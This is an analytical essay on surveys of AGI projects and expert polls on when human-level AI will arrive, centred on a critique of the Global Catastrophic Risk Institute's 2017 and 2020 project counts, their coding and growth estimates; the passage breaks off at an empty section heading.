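# Surveys of AGI projects and of expert opinion on when human-level AI will arrive

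## Surveys of projects and surveys of opinion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, whereas narrow AI handles one task or one family of tasks. People often use two kinds of survey to judge how near AGI is. In one, researchers look for the companies, universities and other groups that are trying to build AGI, and describe each group. In the other, they ask people, usually AI researchers, when they expect AGI to arrive. Websites and newspapers then collect the dates from many of these opinion surveys into lists, which is where many readers see them.

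The figures "72 projects in 2020" and "a 50% chance by 2042" are easier to quote than to interpret. What they show about the arrival of AGI depends on what the investigators counted as a project, what their respondents took "human-level" to mean, who the respondents were, and how the investigators combined several hundred answers into one year.

### AGI, human-level AI, superintelligence and singularity

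The definition of AGI above comes from the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. It concerns breadth and sets no standard of performance. "Human-level AI" means a machine that does as well as people do, though which people, at which tasks and at what cost varies between questionnaires. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and its human authors checked, combines breadth and performance. It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Many writers also combine the two, so in practice "AGI" and "human-level AI" often mean the same thing.

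Forecasts can still differ depending on whether the AI is narrow or broad. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences about two ways of automating 90% of the tasks that humans do for pay, one using many narrow systems together and the other using a single broadly capable system. The median answer for a 50% chance was 25 years for the narrow systems and 32.5 years for the broad one.

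Superintelligence, which lies further up the same scale, usually means a system considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the experts whom the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled in 2012 expected the step from human-level machines to superintelligence to take up to 30 years, so a date forecast for AGI may be decades too early for superintelligence.

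*¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, from the news site ViveUSA, defines the "singularity" as a hypothetical moment when AI passes human abilities and could develop new versions of itself at a speed that is hard to control. It gives 2045 as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's approximate date for this. People often use the word as a synonym for AGI, on the argument that machines that can do everything people can do will also be able to do AI research, so they will build better machines, which will build better ones still. The last part of that argument is a prediction about how fast research goes when machines do it, and one can accept AGI but reject that prediction.

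For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI systems might come to improve themselves recursively but disagreed about when. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave that a 20% chance. Superforecasters, who are skilled generalist forecasters and need not know much about AI, gave it 8%. Even for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects, the forecasters' estimate was only 18%.

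A poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers also separate the two ideas in the other direction. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and defined each term. AGI already existed according to 22.3%, and recursive self-improvement according to 26.2%, so at least four people must believe that machines already improve themselves without being general. Only 5.9% thought that superintelligence existed. The percentages deserve little weight because the sample was small.

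### What each instrument observes

Investigators compile a project survey from public text. They read scholarly papers, company websites, code repositories and press articles, decide which groups are working on AGI, and record details such as each group's country, type of institution, size and stated goals. They can only infer whether a group really pursues the goals on its website. The total number of groups is also an inference, and GCRI calls its count a lower bound because the search will miss any group that publishes nothing.

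The number of projects also doesn't show when AGI will arrive. The count would be 72 whether every group was on the wrong track or one was a year from success. Estimating a date from the count would require knowing how much staff, money and computing power AGI takes and how well each group uses them. A list of projects can only show us where to look for that information.

Opinion surveys do produce dates, but only from the people who chose to reply. To forecast from those dates, one has to assume that the people who replied think like those who did not, that a number typed into a form reflects a considered belief, and that the belief is a good guide to what will happen. The third assumption seems to me much the weakest. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts has maintained since, compares AI researchers with a dam designer estimating how long a dam will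 take to build. The designer can draw on experience, but the future of AI is arguably far from anyone's expertise, even if AI researchers are closer to it than the rest of us.

A compilation gathers forecasts that other people have published, and its maker has to make substantial choices about which to include and how to make them comparable. *AI timeline predictions* includes 257 predictions made since the time of Alan Turing, of which only 95 "could be construed" as timelines for human-level AI. Very few of those 95 stated a year with a 50% chance; some gave ranges, and some concerned child-like or superintelligent machines. AISafety.info's *When do experts think human level AI will be created*, a more recent compilation, includes a warning that its forecasts predict different things and that selection bias affects the choice of both surveys and participants. The same cautions apply to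 the firm AIMultiple's long web page of forecasts. A long list also looks like more evidence than it is if several entries come from the same respondents.

### Reading a probability forecast

In most recent surveys, respondents give probabilities. Suppose a respondent gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. This forecast is *cumulative*, meaning that each figure covers everything up to that year, so the 50% includes the 10%. If $T$ is the year of arrival, the respondent has given three points on the curve $F(t)=P(T\le t)$, which never falls as $t$ increases. Subtracting one point from the next gives the probability of arrival between those two years.

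| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 10% | |
| 2031–2045 | 40% | 2.7 points |
| 2046–2090 | 40% | 0.9 points |
| After 2090, or never | 10% | |

The median date is the year at which the curve reaches 50%, here 2045. The respondent thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. On a smooth curve, the chance that it arrives in 2045 itself is only between one and three per cent, so the median should not be reported as a prediction for that year. 2045 is not the most likely year either, since the chance per year is about three times as high in the period before it as in the period after. Some older surveys asked simply when human-level AI would arrive, and AI Impacts finds it unclear how people interpret such a question. Two people with the same view may give different dates if one answers with the most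 likely year and the other with the 50% year.

The median also moves just because time passes. If 2030 passes without human-level AI, our respondent has to drop the 10% and rescale the rest. The new median falls where the old curve stood at 55%, because $(0.55-0.10)/0.90=0.5$. A straight line between the stated points puts that between five and six years after 2045. The respondent's only new information is that human-level AI has not arrived yet. So the median can move somewhat later from one survey to the next without anyone becoming more pessimistic, but a move earlier requires a real change of mind or a different set of respondents.

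The curve need not reach 100%. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 15 of the 164 people who completed the questionnaire gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which the investigators read as "never". A person who thinks the total chance is below 50% has no median date. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted each respondent's answers with a gamma distribution, a standard curve that eventually climbs to 100%. They note that respondents may not believe the chance ever gets that high, and they advise care with the far end of the curve.

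The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions*, for example, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Summarizing this forecast as "AGI in 2034" omits the 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and the 25% chance that it does not arrive by 2045.

A group's median date needs still more care, because it also hides how far the members differ. Half the group may have given much later years, so the median doesn't show that experts agree. The ViveUSA article misrepresents such a figure in its headline, which says researchers predict the year in which AI will take control. Its text correctly reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, and adds that this does not mean AI will take control of the world at that date.

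### From 1972 to the first project survey

The earliest known poll on the question dates from 1972. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to reach a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", and when the field would yield significant industrial spin-off and contribute to the study of the brain. Donald Michie, of the University of Edinburgh, thought such forecasts should have an objective basis but lacked one, and he offered the poll as a sample of subjective opinion. Another question was about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few "overwhelming".

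According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers on human-level machines split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The median was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that the median in almost every later survey was fewer years away from the time of asking, which fits poorly with early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. She also cautioned that the form seems to have offered only about five possible answers, so people who had 35 years in mind may have rounded up to 50.

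Later accounts of the poll contain small errors. Grace gives the number of respondents as 63. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe them as people attending a lecture series at University College London, but according to Michie's text, those lectures were the source of his article and had nothing to do with the sample. The errors are harmless here, but a compiler who works from secondary accounts will repeat them.

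Almost nobody asked experts this question again for the next three decades. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds, but they asked when prototypes and commercial versions of particular products would arrive. The next poll on human-level AI after Michie's in the AI Impacts catalogue is from 2005. Its respondents were 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies, few of them AI specialists, and their median answer was 2085.

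Sixteen of the catalogue's twenty surveys date from 2009 or later. The first of these surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI, whose median date was 2040. Several later surveys were nearly as small, and their makers acknowledged the limits. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), which describes itself as "a small study of a self selected group", found medians of 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts and its collaborators have repeated since 2016, has larger samples. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the fourth wave, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, has a median date of 2042.

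Surveys of projects have a much shorter history. GCRI published the first survey of AGI projects in 2017, forty-five years after the poll that Michie reported, and a second in 2020. Seth Baum, who co-authored the second, also helped poll the 21 conference-goers in 2009.

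## What counts as an AGI project: how the 2020 survey was made

Seth Baum compiled GCRI's first survey of AGI projects, in 2017, alone. For the 2020 survey, he, McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy searched more widely, tightened the rules for what counted as an AGI project and rechecked the 2017 list. Earlier surveys by other researchers had selected noteworthy AGI systems and described how they worked. GCRI wanted to find every project and record facts that matter for ethics and policy, such as where each one is and whether it works on safety.

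### The search

For GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Baum went through 11 technical review papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar and followed up the leads they produced. A search like this mostly finds people who publish papers and attend AGI conferences.

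In 2020 the team started from Baum's list, read the three most recent years of the journal and the proceedings, and repeated the keyword searches. They also added three sources: Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a site where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They collected most of the data between June and September 2020, searched only in English, and asked colleagues to check a draft for omissions.

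A project counted as active in 2020 if it had produced any visible update between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The update didn't have to show progress towards AGI, since a group might keep its research private. For 2017, the window was 2015 to 2017. The team used the Internet Archive to find out when websites had gone online, and also relied on what projects said about their own history. A project whose website appeared in 2018 but gave 2016 as the founding year counted as active in both periods.

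The figure of 72 therefore covers three years, not just 2020. The list includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber had just shut down, and Brain2Bot, a small Nevada company that ran from about 2015 to 2019. GCRI presents 72 as a lower bound. That is fair for the number of projects active at some point in the three years, if one accepts the team's decisions about what to include. The number active on any one day in 2020 could have been lower.

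### Deciding which candidates count

The 72 active projects either called themselves AGI projects or were trying to build something that the survey team considered AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. Projects that had stopped by 2018 went into an appendix of inactive projects if the team had something new to record. Another appendix describes 69 "other notable projects", which include older inactive projects, work on hardware or safety, and AI groups at large technology companies. A further 39 entries had some stated connection with AGI but showed little or no work on it. The team left any remaining candidates out of the report.

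The hardest decision was how to treat deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. GCRI excluded groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. It did this mainly because there was too much deep-learning research to examine project by project, and including it all would have dominated the results and shown only that many people work on deep learning. Researchers also disagreed about whether deep learning could be extended to AGI or whether AGI would need different algorithms.

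DeepMind and OpenAI still made the list because both said they were pursuing AGI, but a group with similar staff and computers was left out if it described its work as machine learning. GCRI acknowledges the drawback of this rule: if AGI can come from deep learning, the real field looks substantially different from the one it described. This seriously limits the survey's use for judging how near AGI is, especially now that the most capable general systems are products of deep learning.

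Google Brain was one borderline case. Its researchers had worked on AGI with DeepMind, which Google also owned, but GCRI excluded Google Brain as "not sufficiently focused on AGI" because it worked mainly on narrow AI. GCRI included two Chinese companies on evidence that looks no stronger. Baidu's research group had claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI, but GCRI could not see that this was still a significant theme in 2020. Tencent's AI lab did not list AGI among its research interests, though Tencent had reported that a program that beat top players of a video game would ultimately help it towards AGI. Another team could reasonably have included Google Brain and excluded Tencent.

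Outside deep learning, a project did not need to use the term AGI to be counted. The survey counts ACT-R, a theory of human thinking from Carnegie Mellon University with software for simulating it. It also counts Blue Brain, a Swiss project that aims to simulate a mouse brain, because GCRI treats a computer simulation of a brain as a type of AGI. GCRI classed the BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme, as basic neuroscience and so did not count it.

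Using the term "AGI" was also not enough for a project to count. Of the 39 entries with little or no AGI work, 31 are GitHub repositories, and many are connected to AGI only because their owners tagged them "AGI". The repositories include a library for handling dates and times, a program that plays checkers and several reading lists. GCRI suggests that some owners may have used the term to attract attention. One programmer is responsible for three of the 39 entries and three other people for two each, so the entries represent fewer than 39 groups. One repository, project-origin, also appears among the notable projects.

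Most of these are easy to dismiss, but a few are not. Lisa and Nigel are both software assistants. Lisa's makers claim that it runs on a cognitive architecture based on AGI, and Nigel's makers called it "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology". GCRI counted Nigel among its 72 projects but put Lisa with the 39 it excluded, though the two descriptions give no clear reason for treating them differently. Accepting every label at face value would have given a total of 111 projects.

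The total also depends on how GCRI separates one project from another, and it has no written rule for this. It counts Soar, a long-running project at the University of Michigan, together with the company that grew out of it. But it lists NARS, a project at Temple University, separately from ANSNA, a variation on NARS by a research assistant on the same team. It also counts OpenCog and SingularityNET as two projects, although Ben Goertzel leads both and SingularityNET uses OpenCog's technology.

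### Coding the seven attributes

The team then coded each project, using written rules to sort text about it into categories. They chose the attributes from existing debates about AGI policy. For example, a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggests that a race to build AGI is riskier when there are more competitors and when they are closely matched, so GCRI wanted to know how many projects there were and how large they were. The team adjusted the categories as they read.

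| Attribute | Categories | How the team decided |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation, none | More than one type possible; co-authoring papers does not make an institution a partner |
| Open source | Yes, restricted, no | "Yes" if some AGI code is free to download; "restricted" if it is available only on request |
| Military connections | Yes, no, unspecified | Any link counts, even funding for basic research |
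| Nationality | One lead country, any number of partner countries | The lead country is where the project's leadership is |
| Stated goals | Humanitarian, intellectualist, profit, transhumanist, ecocentric, animal welfare, unspecified | Several goals possible; explicit statements only |
| Engagement on safety | Active, moderate, dismissive, unspecified | "Active" requires dedicated work; acknowledging the issue is "moderate" |
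| Size | Small (up to about 5 full-time staff), small-medium (5–15), medium (15–30), medium-large (30–50), large (50 or more) | Staff numbers, adjusted for funding, publications and other signs |

A project is "intellectualist" if it pursues AGI for the sake of knowledge or as an intellectual achievement, "ecocentric" if it is meant to benefit natural ecosystems, and "transhumanist" if it is meant to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself.

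Many of the entries need little interpretation, such as classifying the University of Southern California as an academic institution in the United States. Stated goals need the most, and GCRI advises readers to treat those results more loosely than the others. The team counted only explicit statements by a project or its members, ignoring context and statements by parent companies. So a company that sells software was coded as having "profit" as a goal only if it said so, and only three of the 45 projects at for-profit companies received that code. This rule meant the team did not have to guess at motives, but the results describe only what projects say in public.

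Even explicit statements left room for judgement. DeepMind had named climate change as a problem that AI could help with, and the goal could be to benefit humanity, ecosystems or both. The team chose "humanitarian" because DeepMind had mentioned climate change when discussing humanity's challenges.

Other decisions are harder to defend. GCRI defines the profit goal as building AGI to make money for its builders. It assigned this goal to Curious AI, a Finnish company, for promising its *customers* savings and new business opportunities. It coded the goals of Cognitive Science & Solutions, an American company, as unspecified, although the company had written that there was no shortage of opportunities to "monetize our technology", which is much closer to the definition. Only three projects are in the profit category, so a couple of decisions like these make a large difference.

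The safety codes have similar problems. GCRI found no direct safety work by CommAI, a Facebook project, but coded it as moderate because Facebook had helped found the Partnership on AI, which expresses concern about AI safety. Microsoft had also helped found the Partnership, but GCRI coded Microsoft's research group as unspecified. The report also lists Leabra, a project that models the brain, as moderate in the introduction to an appendix but as active in Leabra's own entry.

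### Would other coders agree?

GCRI calls its method "fundamentally interpretive", says that other researchers may read the same evidence differently, and presents its results as one view of the field. For each project, the survey links to the evidence and often quotes it, which lets readers find cases like Curious AI.

However, the 2020 survey does not report how often its coders agreed. The usual check is to have two people code the same sample of projects separately and compare their answers before discussing them. Researchers then report the percentage of matching answers, or a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance. Without such a figure, we can't tell how many of the codes would change if somebody else did the work. A difference of two or three projects between categories, or between 2017 and 2020, could easily come from the coding, though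 a large difference is less likely to. Deciding which projects to include also takes judgement, so the total of 72 has the same uncertainty.

The nearest thing to a check on the coding is the team's revision of the 2017 codes. They changed 46 codes, 22 because the project had changed, 18 because the rules had changed, and 6 to correct errors or oversights. Six corrections is few, since Baum's 45 projects have about 360 codes, counting lead and partner countries separately. But this is weak evidence that independent coders would agree, because the team started from Baum's codes and Baum was one of its members. People who review existing answers usually change only the clearly wrong ones, so coders starting from scratch might choose differently in all the doubtful cases.

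### Did the number of projects grow?

The first survey found 45 projects and the second found 72, an increase of 60%. Most of the increase came from the better search. Of the 72 projects, 33 were already on Baum's list and 39 were new. The new search methods produced 26 of those 39 (14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader). Without those methods, the team would have found only 13 new projects, for a total of 46, one more than Baum had found three years earlier.

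GCRI also approached the problem from the other end, by working out how many projects its 2020 methods would have found in 2017. It could not search Crunchbase and GitHub as they had been in 2017, so it looked at the history of the projects it had just discovered. Of the 39 new ones, 24 had already been active in 2017. The team also found one, BasicAI, that had been active in 2017 but had stopped since. That gives a revised count for 2017 of

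$$45 + 1 + 24 = 70.$$

On this basis, the number of projects grew from 70 to 72, or about 3%. GCRI found that 57 of the 70 were still active in 2020, so 13 had stopped, and 15 others had started.

The revised comparison is still slightly uneven, because young projects are easier to find after a few years. Six of the 24 had no website until after 2017, so Baum could not have found them at the time. Some may have been working in secret, and others may have been slow to put up a website. The team had no such hindsight for 2020 and suspected that it had missed about six active projects. Adding them gives 78 projects, 11% more than 70. This adjustment is very rough, because a count of six is compatible with an underlying average of anywhere between about 2 and 13, which would put the growth between 6% and 21%.

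There is also a bias in the opposite direction, which may be just as large. The revised count for 2017 includes only projects that left enough traces to be found in 2020, and projects that fail leave fewer traces. Of Baum's original 45 projects, 12 (27%) had stopped by the second survey, compared with only one (4%) of the 25 that the team later added to the 2017 count. Most of the additions were small companies and personal projects, and there's no obvious reason why these should last so much longer than the university projects and large companies on Baum's list. The team probably failed to find many of those that had disappeared.

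GCRI thinks it unlikely that many such projects are missing, because Crunchbase and GitHub profiles tend to stay online after a project ends. But a profile alone may not be enough. Three of the 39 rejected entries were companies whose Crunchbase profiles mentioned AGI but whose websites no longer worked, and the team could find nothing else about them.

If the projects Baum missed had stopped at the same rate as those he found, 73% of them would have survived. The 24 survivors would then have come from about 33 missed projects, bringing the 2017 total to 78, the same as the adjusted total for 2020.

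| Comparison | 2017 | 2020 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published counts | 45 | 72 | 60% |
| 2017 methods in both years | 45 | 46 | 2% |
| 2017 count revised in 2020 | 70 | 72 | 3% |
| Also adding six projects not yet visible in 2020 | 70 | 78 | 11% |
| Also adding about eight lost projects from 2017 | 78 | 78 | 0% |

The last row depends on a guess about survival rates, so it does not show that growth was exactly zero. But the 60% figure is not a reliable measure of growth, and the data are compatible with no growth. Both surveys also cover only the kinds of project that GCRI chose to count, which leaves out nearly all of the recent "explosion" of deep learning work that its report mentions.

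## What the 2020 survey found and what a count of projects shows

If the number of AGI projects barely changed between 2017 and 2020, the 2020 survey is more useful for its findings about what the projects were like. A project with the most common value for every attribute would be a small private company in the United States that states humanitarian goals, publishes no code and has no known position on AGI safety. Only two of the 72 projects, ORBAI and Prome, fit this description, so the totals are a poor guide to any single project.

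| Attribute | 2017 (revised count) | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 20 with a lead organisation, 36 in all | 23 with a lead organisation, 37 in all |
| Institution | 32 private corporation, 21 academic, 6 public corporation, 6 nonprofit, 4 government, 4 none | 39 private corporation, 15 academic, 6 public corporation, 6 nonprofit, 3 government, 7 none |
| Lead country | | 32 US, 5 China, 4 UK, 29 elsewhere, 2 unknown |
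| Code | 32 open, 3 on request, 35 closed | 33 open, 5 on request, 34 closed |
| Military connections | 10 | 9 |
| Main stated goals | 33 humanitarian, 28 intellectual | 38 humanitarian, 26 intellectual |
| Engagement on safety | 16 active, 11 moderate, 4 dismissive, 39 unspecified | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unspecified |
| Size | 28 small, 21 small-medium, 15 medium, 2 medium-large, 4 large | 30 small, 23 small-medium, 13 medium, 2 medium-large, 4 large |

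Some projects have two types of institution or several goals, and 18 of those in 2020 stated no goal that GCRI could classify.

A recount of the 72 project entries gives the same totals for 2020, but the text of the report contains small errors. It names only nine of the ten projects that had military connections in 2017. The missing one is evidently Cyc, a long-running American attempt to give computers common sense. The report also describes a decrease in the number of projects with a Chinese partner, when the number rose from three to four.

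The largest changes after 2017 are the rise in private companies and the fall in academic projects. GCRI attributes the fall mainly to project leaders retiring or moving to other work, and expects that more retirements could reduce the number further. The actual rise in companies may be smaller, because small companies that closed before 2020 were among the projects the search was most likely to miss.

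### The clusters

GCRI sorts many of the projects into three clusters on a chart: companies that engage with safety and say they want to benefit humanity, academic projects that do not engage with safety and want to advance knowledge, and small private companies that do not engage with safety and have a range of goals. The report describes no statistical method for finding these clusters. "Engaged" on the chart means active or moderate engagement. "Not engaged" combines the four projects that dismiss safety concerns with the 38 whose position GCRI could not establish.

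By these codes, 15 projects are in the humanitarian company cluster, including DeepMind, OpenAI and the San Francisco robotics firm Vicarious. The academic cluster has seven projects, four of which are connected to the American military, mostly through research funding. The small company cluster is the largest, with 19 projects if one includes the AGI work of the large Chinese technology companies Baidu and Tencent, where GCRI found only small teams. The remaining 31 projects fit none of the three clusters.

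The difference in goals between companies and universities is large, but the difference in safety is not.

| | Corporate projects | Academic projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 45 | 15 |
| State humanitarian goals | 26 (58%) | 6 (40%) |
| State intellectual goals | 11 (24%) | 12 (80%) |
| Active or moderate on safety | 20 (44%) | 6 (40%) |
| Active on safety | 10 (22%) | 5 (33%) |

Soar, which belongs to both a university and a company, appears in both columns. Without the projects of mixed type, which GCRI leaves out, 19 of 42 companies and 5 of 13 academic projects were engaged on safety. If one more of those 13 academic projects had been engaged, the academic share would have been the higher one. Academic projects were more likely than companies to have dedicated safety work, so the survey doesn't support the claim that academics in particular neglected safety.

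Companies with humanitarian goals were more likely to be engaged with safety, with 15 of 26 engaged compared with 5 of the other 19. This might reflect a real concern for society, or it might reflect how much each company writes, since a company with a long website has more chances to mention both humanity and safety.

### What "unspecified" and "humanitarian" mean

GCRI concludes that "most projects are not adequately addressing AGI safety issues", but the data don't show how many projects were active on safety. The number was 18 of 72 (25%) if none of the 38 unspecified projects did any dedicated safety work, and 56 (78%) if all of them did.

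GCRI acknowledges that some projects may work on safety without saying so, but still considers the data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect". Silence is some evidence of neglect, because a project with a safety team has good reason to mention it to funders and recruits. It is weaker evidence when the project is one person with a single web page, or a psychology project such as ACT-R, whose researchers may not think of their model of human thinking as a potential danger. Most of the unspecified projects probably did little on safety, but that is an inference from what such groups are usually like, not something the investigators observed.

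The projects labeled active may also have done less than the label implies. Cognitive Science & Solutions received the label for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Cyc received it because a partner company claimed that human experts could check the system's reasoning. Susaro, a small firm, promised an unprecedented degree of safety, but its leader had also dismissed a whole class of AGI disaster scenarios as logically incoherent. None of this is comparable to the joint research on long-term safety by DeepMind and OpenAI, which received the same label.

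Stated goals are an even weaker guide to motives. GCRI coded Graphen, which sells AI products to businesses, as humanitarian because it wanted to "make an impact in real life", and Prome because its founder wanted to "push humanity forward", but many companies could say the same. The report names three companies that explicitly rejected profit as a goal, though its entry for one of them, WILLIAM, describes it as a nonprofit. The same number stated profit as a goal.

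GCRI accepts most of this. It says that more companies probably seek profit than admit it, and that a project could pursue its own interests behind a responsible public image. It also points out that one humanitarian project might aim for prosperity while another aims for freedom or happiness. The 38 projects counted as humanitarian may therefore not share a goal.

### One hobbyist counts as much as DeepMind

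The projects in the survey ranged from side projects that took up less than one person's working week to projects with more than 100 full-time staff, and each counts as one project. Of the 39 projects that GCRI added in 2020, 37 were small or small-medium, so the rise from 45 to 72 in the published totals added far fewer people than it seems to.

If a small project has 3 staff, a small-medium one 10, a medium one 22, a medium-large one 40 and a large one 100, the 72 projects would have roughly 1,090 staff in total.

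| | Share of projects | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 small projects | 42% | 8% |
| The 4 large projects | 6% | 37% |
| Projects active on safety | 25% | 38% |
| Projects with a lead organisation in the US | 44% | 45% |
| Projects with a lead organisation in Switzerland | 4% | 20% |
| Projects with a lead organisation in China | 7% | 4% |

The results on safety look better because DeepMind and OpenAI were both large and active on safety. The American share hardly changes. Switzerland's share is five times as high because two of the four large projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were brain-simulation efforts based at a university in Lausanne.

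The Swiss result also shows the weakness of counting staff. On these assumptions, four times as many people worked on listed projects in Switzerland as in China, but that doesn't mean Switzerland was closer to AGI. GCRI uses size as a stand-in for the ability to build AGI and warns that it may be misleading. Ability also depends on talent, money, computing power, management and whether the technical approach can work, and the survey team could not judge these from public statements.

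### The policy conclusions

GCRI expects international agreement on AGI to be easier because most projects are in the United States and allied countries. It recommends examining how companies govern themselves, using review boards for risky research at universities, and focusing on the largest projects. It also suggests that governments will mainly regulate AGI rather than build it, and that open-source code will make regulation harder because anyone anywhere can use it.

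The recommendation about companies is sound despite the problems above. Three-fifths of the projects were at least partly corporate even before weighting by size, and the companies' silence about profit makes outside scrutiny more important. The advice to focus on large projects is also sound, though GCRI itself cautions that a small, underfunded group might get lucky. Review boards may be a good idea for universities, but the supposed contrast between careless academics and careful companies is a poor argument for them.

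The conclusion about international agreement depends heavily on the rule that excluded most deep learning. The team looked for AGI work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba and listed five laboratories there that worked on narrow AI. A survey that included such groups would have found much more activity in China, but also much more in the United States.

GCRI also infers from the six projects that operated in both China and the United States that the relationship between the two countries is "more cooperative than competitive". In most cases, a company simply had staff or an office in each country. Baidu had an office in California, Tencent had one in Seattle, and the American company AIBrain had one in Shenzhen. Multinational companies often have offices in rival countries, so this is very weak evidence about whether two governments would cooperate on a dangerous technology.

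A similar problem affects the argument that a risky race to build AGI may be avoidable. GCRI cites shared goals and the many links between projects, such as shared staff and joint research, as signs of a cooperative community. But people who move between organisations can also create competitors. One link the report cites is joint safety research by DeepMind and OpenAI, which Dario Amodei of OpenAI helped lead. He then left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which competes with both companies.

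GCRI found no large government projects, partly because of how it classified projects. The European Commission had committed about $1 billion to the Human Brain Project over ten years, but GCRI classed the project as academic because a university ran it. GCRI counted the China Brain Project, a programme of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as a government project but coded it as small. GCRI notes that its institutional categories understate the role of governments, which also funded several other projects.

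Military work is harder still to assess, and for 61 projects GCRI could not establish whether there was any military connection. Seven of the nine projects with known military connections were American, and most of these had research grants from bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Cyc had analysed terrorism for the American military, and Soar's sister company advertised tactical applications. The two Chinese projects had worked with an academy of military medicine. GCRI found no sign that any military was seeking AGI for a decisive strategic advantage, but added that a government would probably keep such a programme secret.

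Outsiders also gain less from open code than the total of 33 suggests. A project counted if it had published any AGI code, so OpenAI qualified, even though in 2020 it let outside developers use GPT-3, its most advanced language model, only through a service it controlled. A developer's published code is of limited use to someone who lacks the trained model and the computers to run it.

### What has changed since 2020

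Neither GCRI nor anyone else appears to have published a later survey of AGI projects with the same design, but what happened to individual projects gives some idea of how the field has changed. The six projects in the top two size categories fared very differently.

| Project | Size in 2020 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Large | Merged with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind |
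| OpenAI | Large | Launched ChatGPT in 2022; its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in 2025 |
| Human Brain Project | Large | Ended in 2023 |
| Blue Brain | Large | Ended in 2024 |
| Vicarious | Medium-large | Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought it in 2022 |
| Microsoft Research AI | Medium-large | Microsoft set up a separate superintelligence team in 2025 |

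Size was therefore a mixed guide. The same size category included DeepMind and OpenAI, which became leading developers, and two brain-simulation projects that have since closed. Google's merger also fits poorly with the survey's boundaries. GCRI excluded Google Brain as too narrow, but less than three years later Google combined it with DeepMind to speed up work on general systems.

Several of today's best-known developers did not exist in September 2020, when GCRI finished collecting data, so even a complete list of AGI projects could not have included them. Anthropic was founded in 2021, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023, and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All four build on deep learning.

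Other developers were already large companies. The team searched Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter with particular care and found no AGI projects at any of them. Amazon created an AGI team in 2023 and opened an AGI laboratory in San Francisco the next year. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and merged it with xAI in 2025.

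Apple appears not to have announced an AGI project. It has put AI features into its products, and in January 2026 it agreed to base new Apple models on Google's. GCRI warned in 2020 that Apple was secretive and that a lack of public evidence did not rule out private work, and that caution still applies.

Facebook was on the list only because of CommAI, a medium-sized project to develop general-purpose software agents. Its parent company, now called Meta, made general intelligence a company-wide goal in 2024 and set up a superintelligence laboratory in 2025.

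These announcements could add several projects to a new survey even if the research had stayed the same. Amazon and Alibaba have now said that they are trying to build AGI, so they would probably qualify under the 2020 rules. Some of the companies also started new work and spent far more money, but a count of projects cannot distinguish that from a greater willingness to use the word "AGI".

### What a count can show about timing

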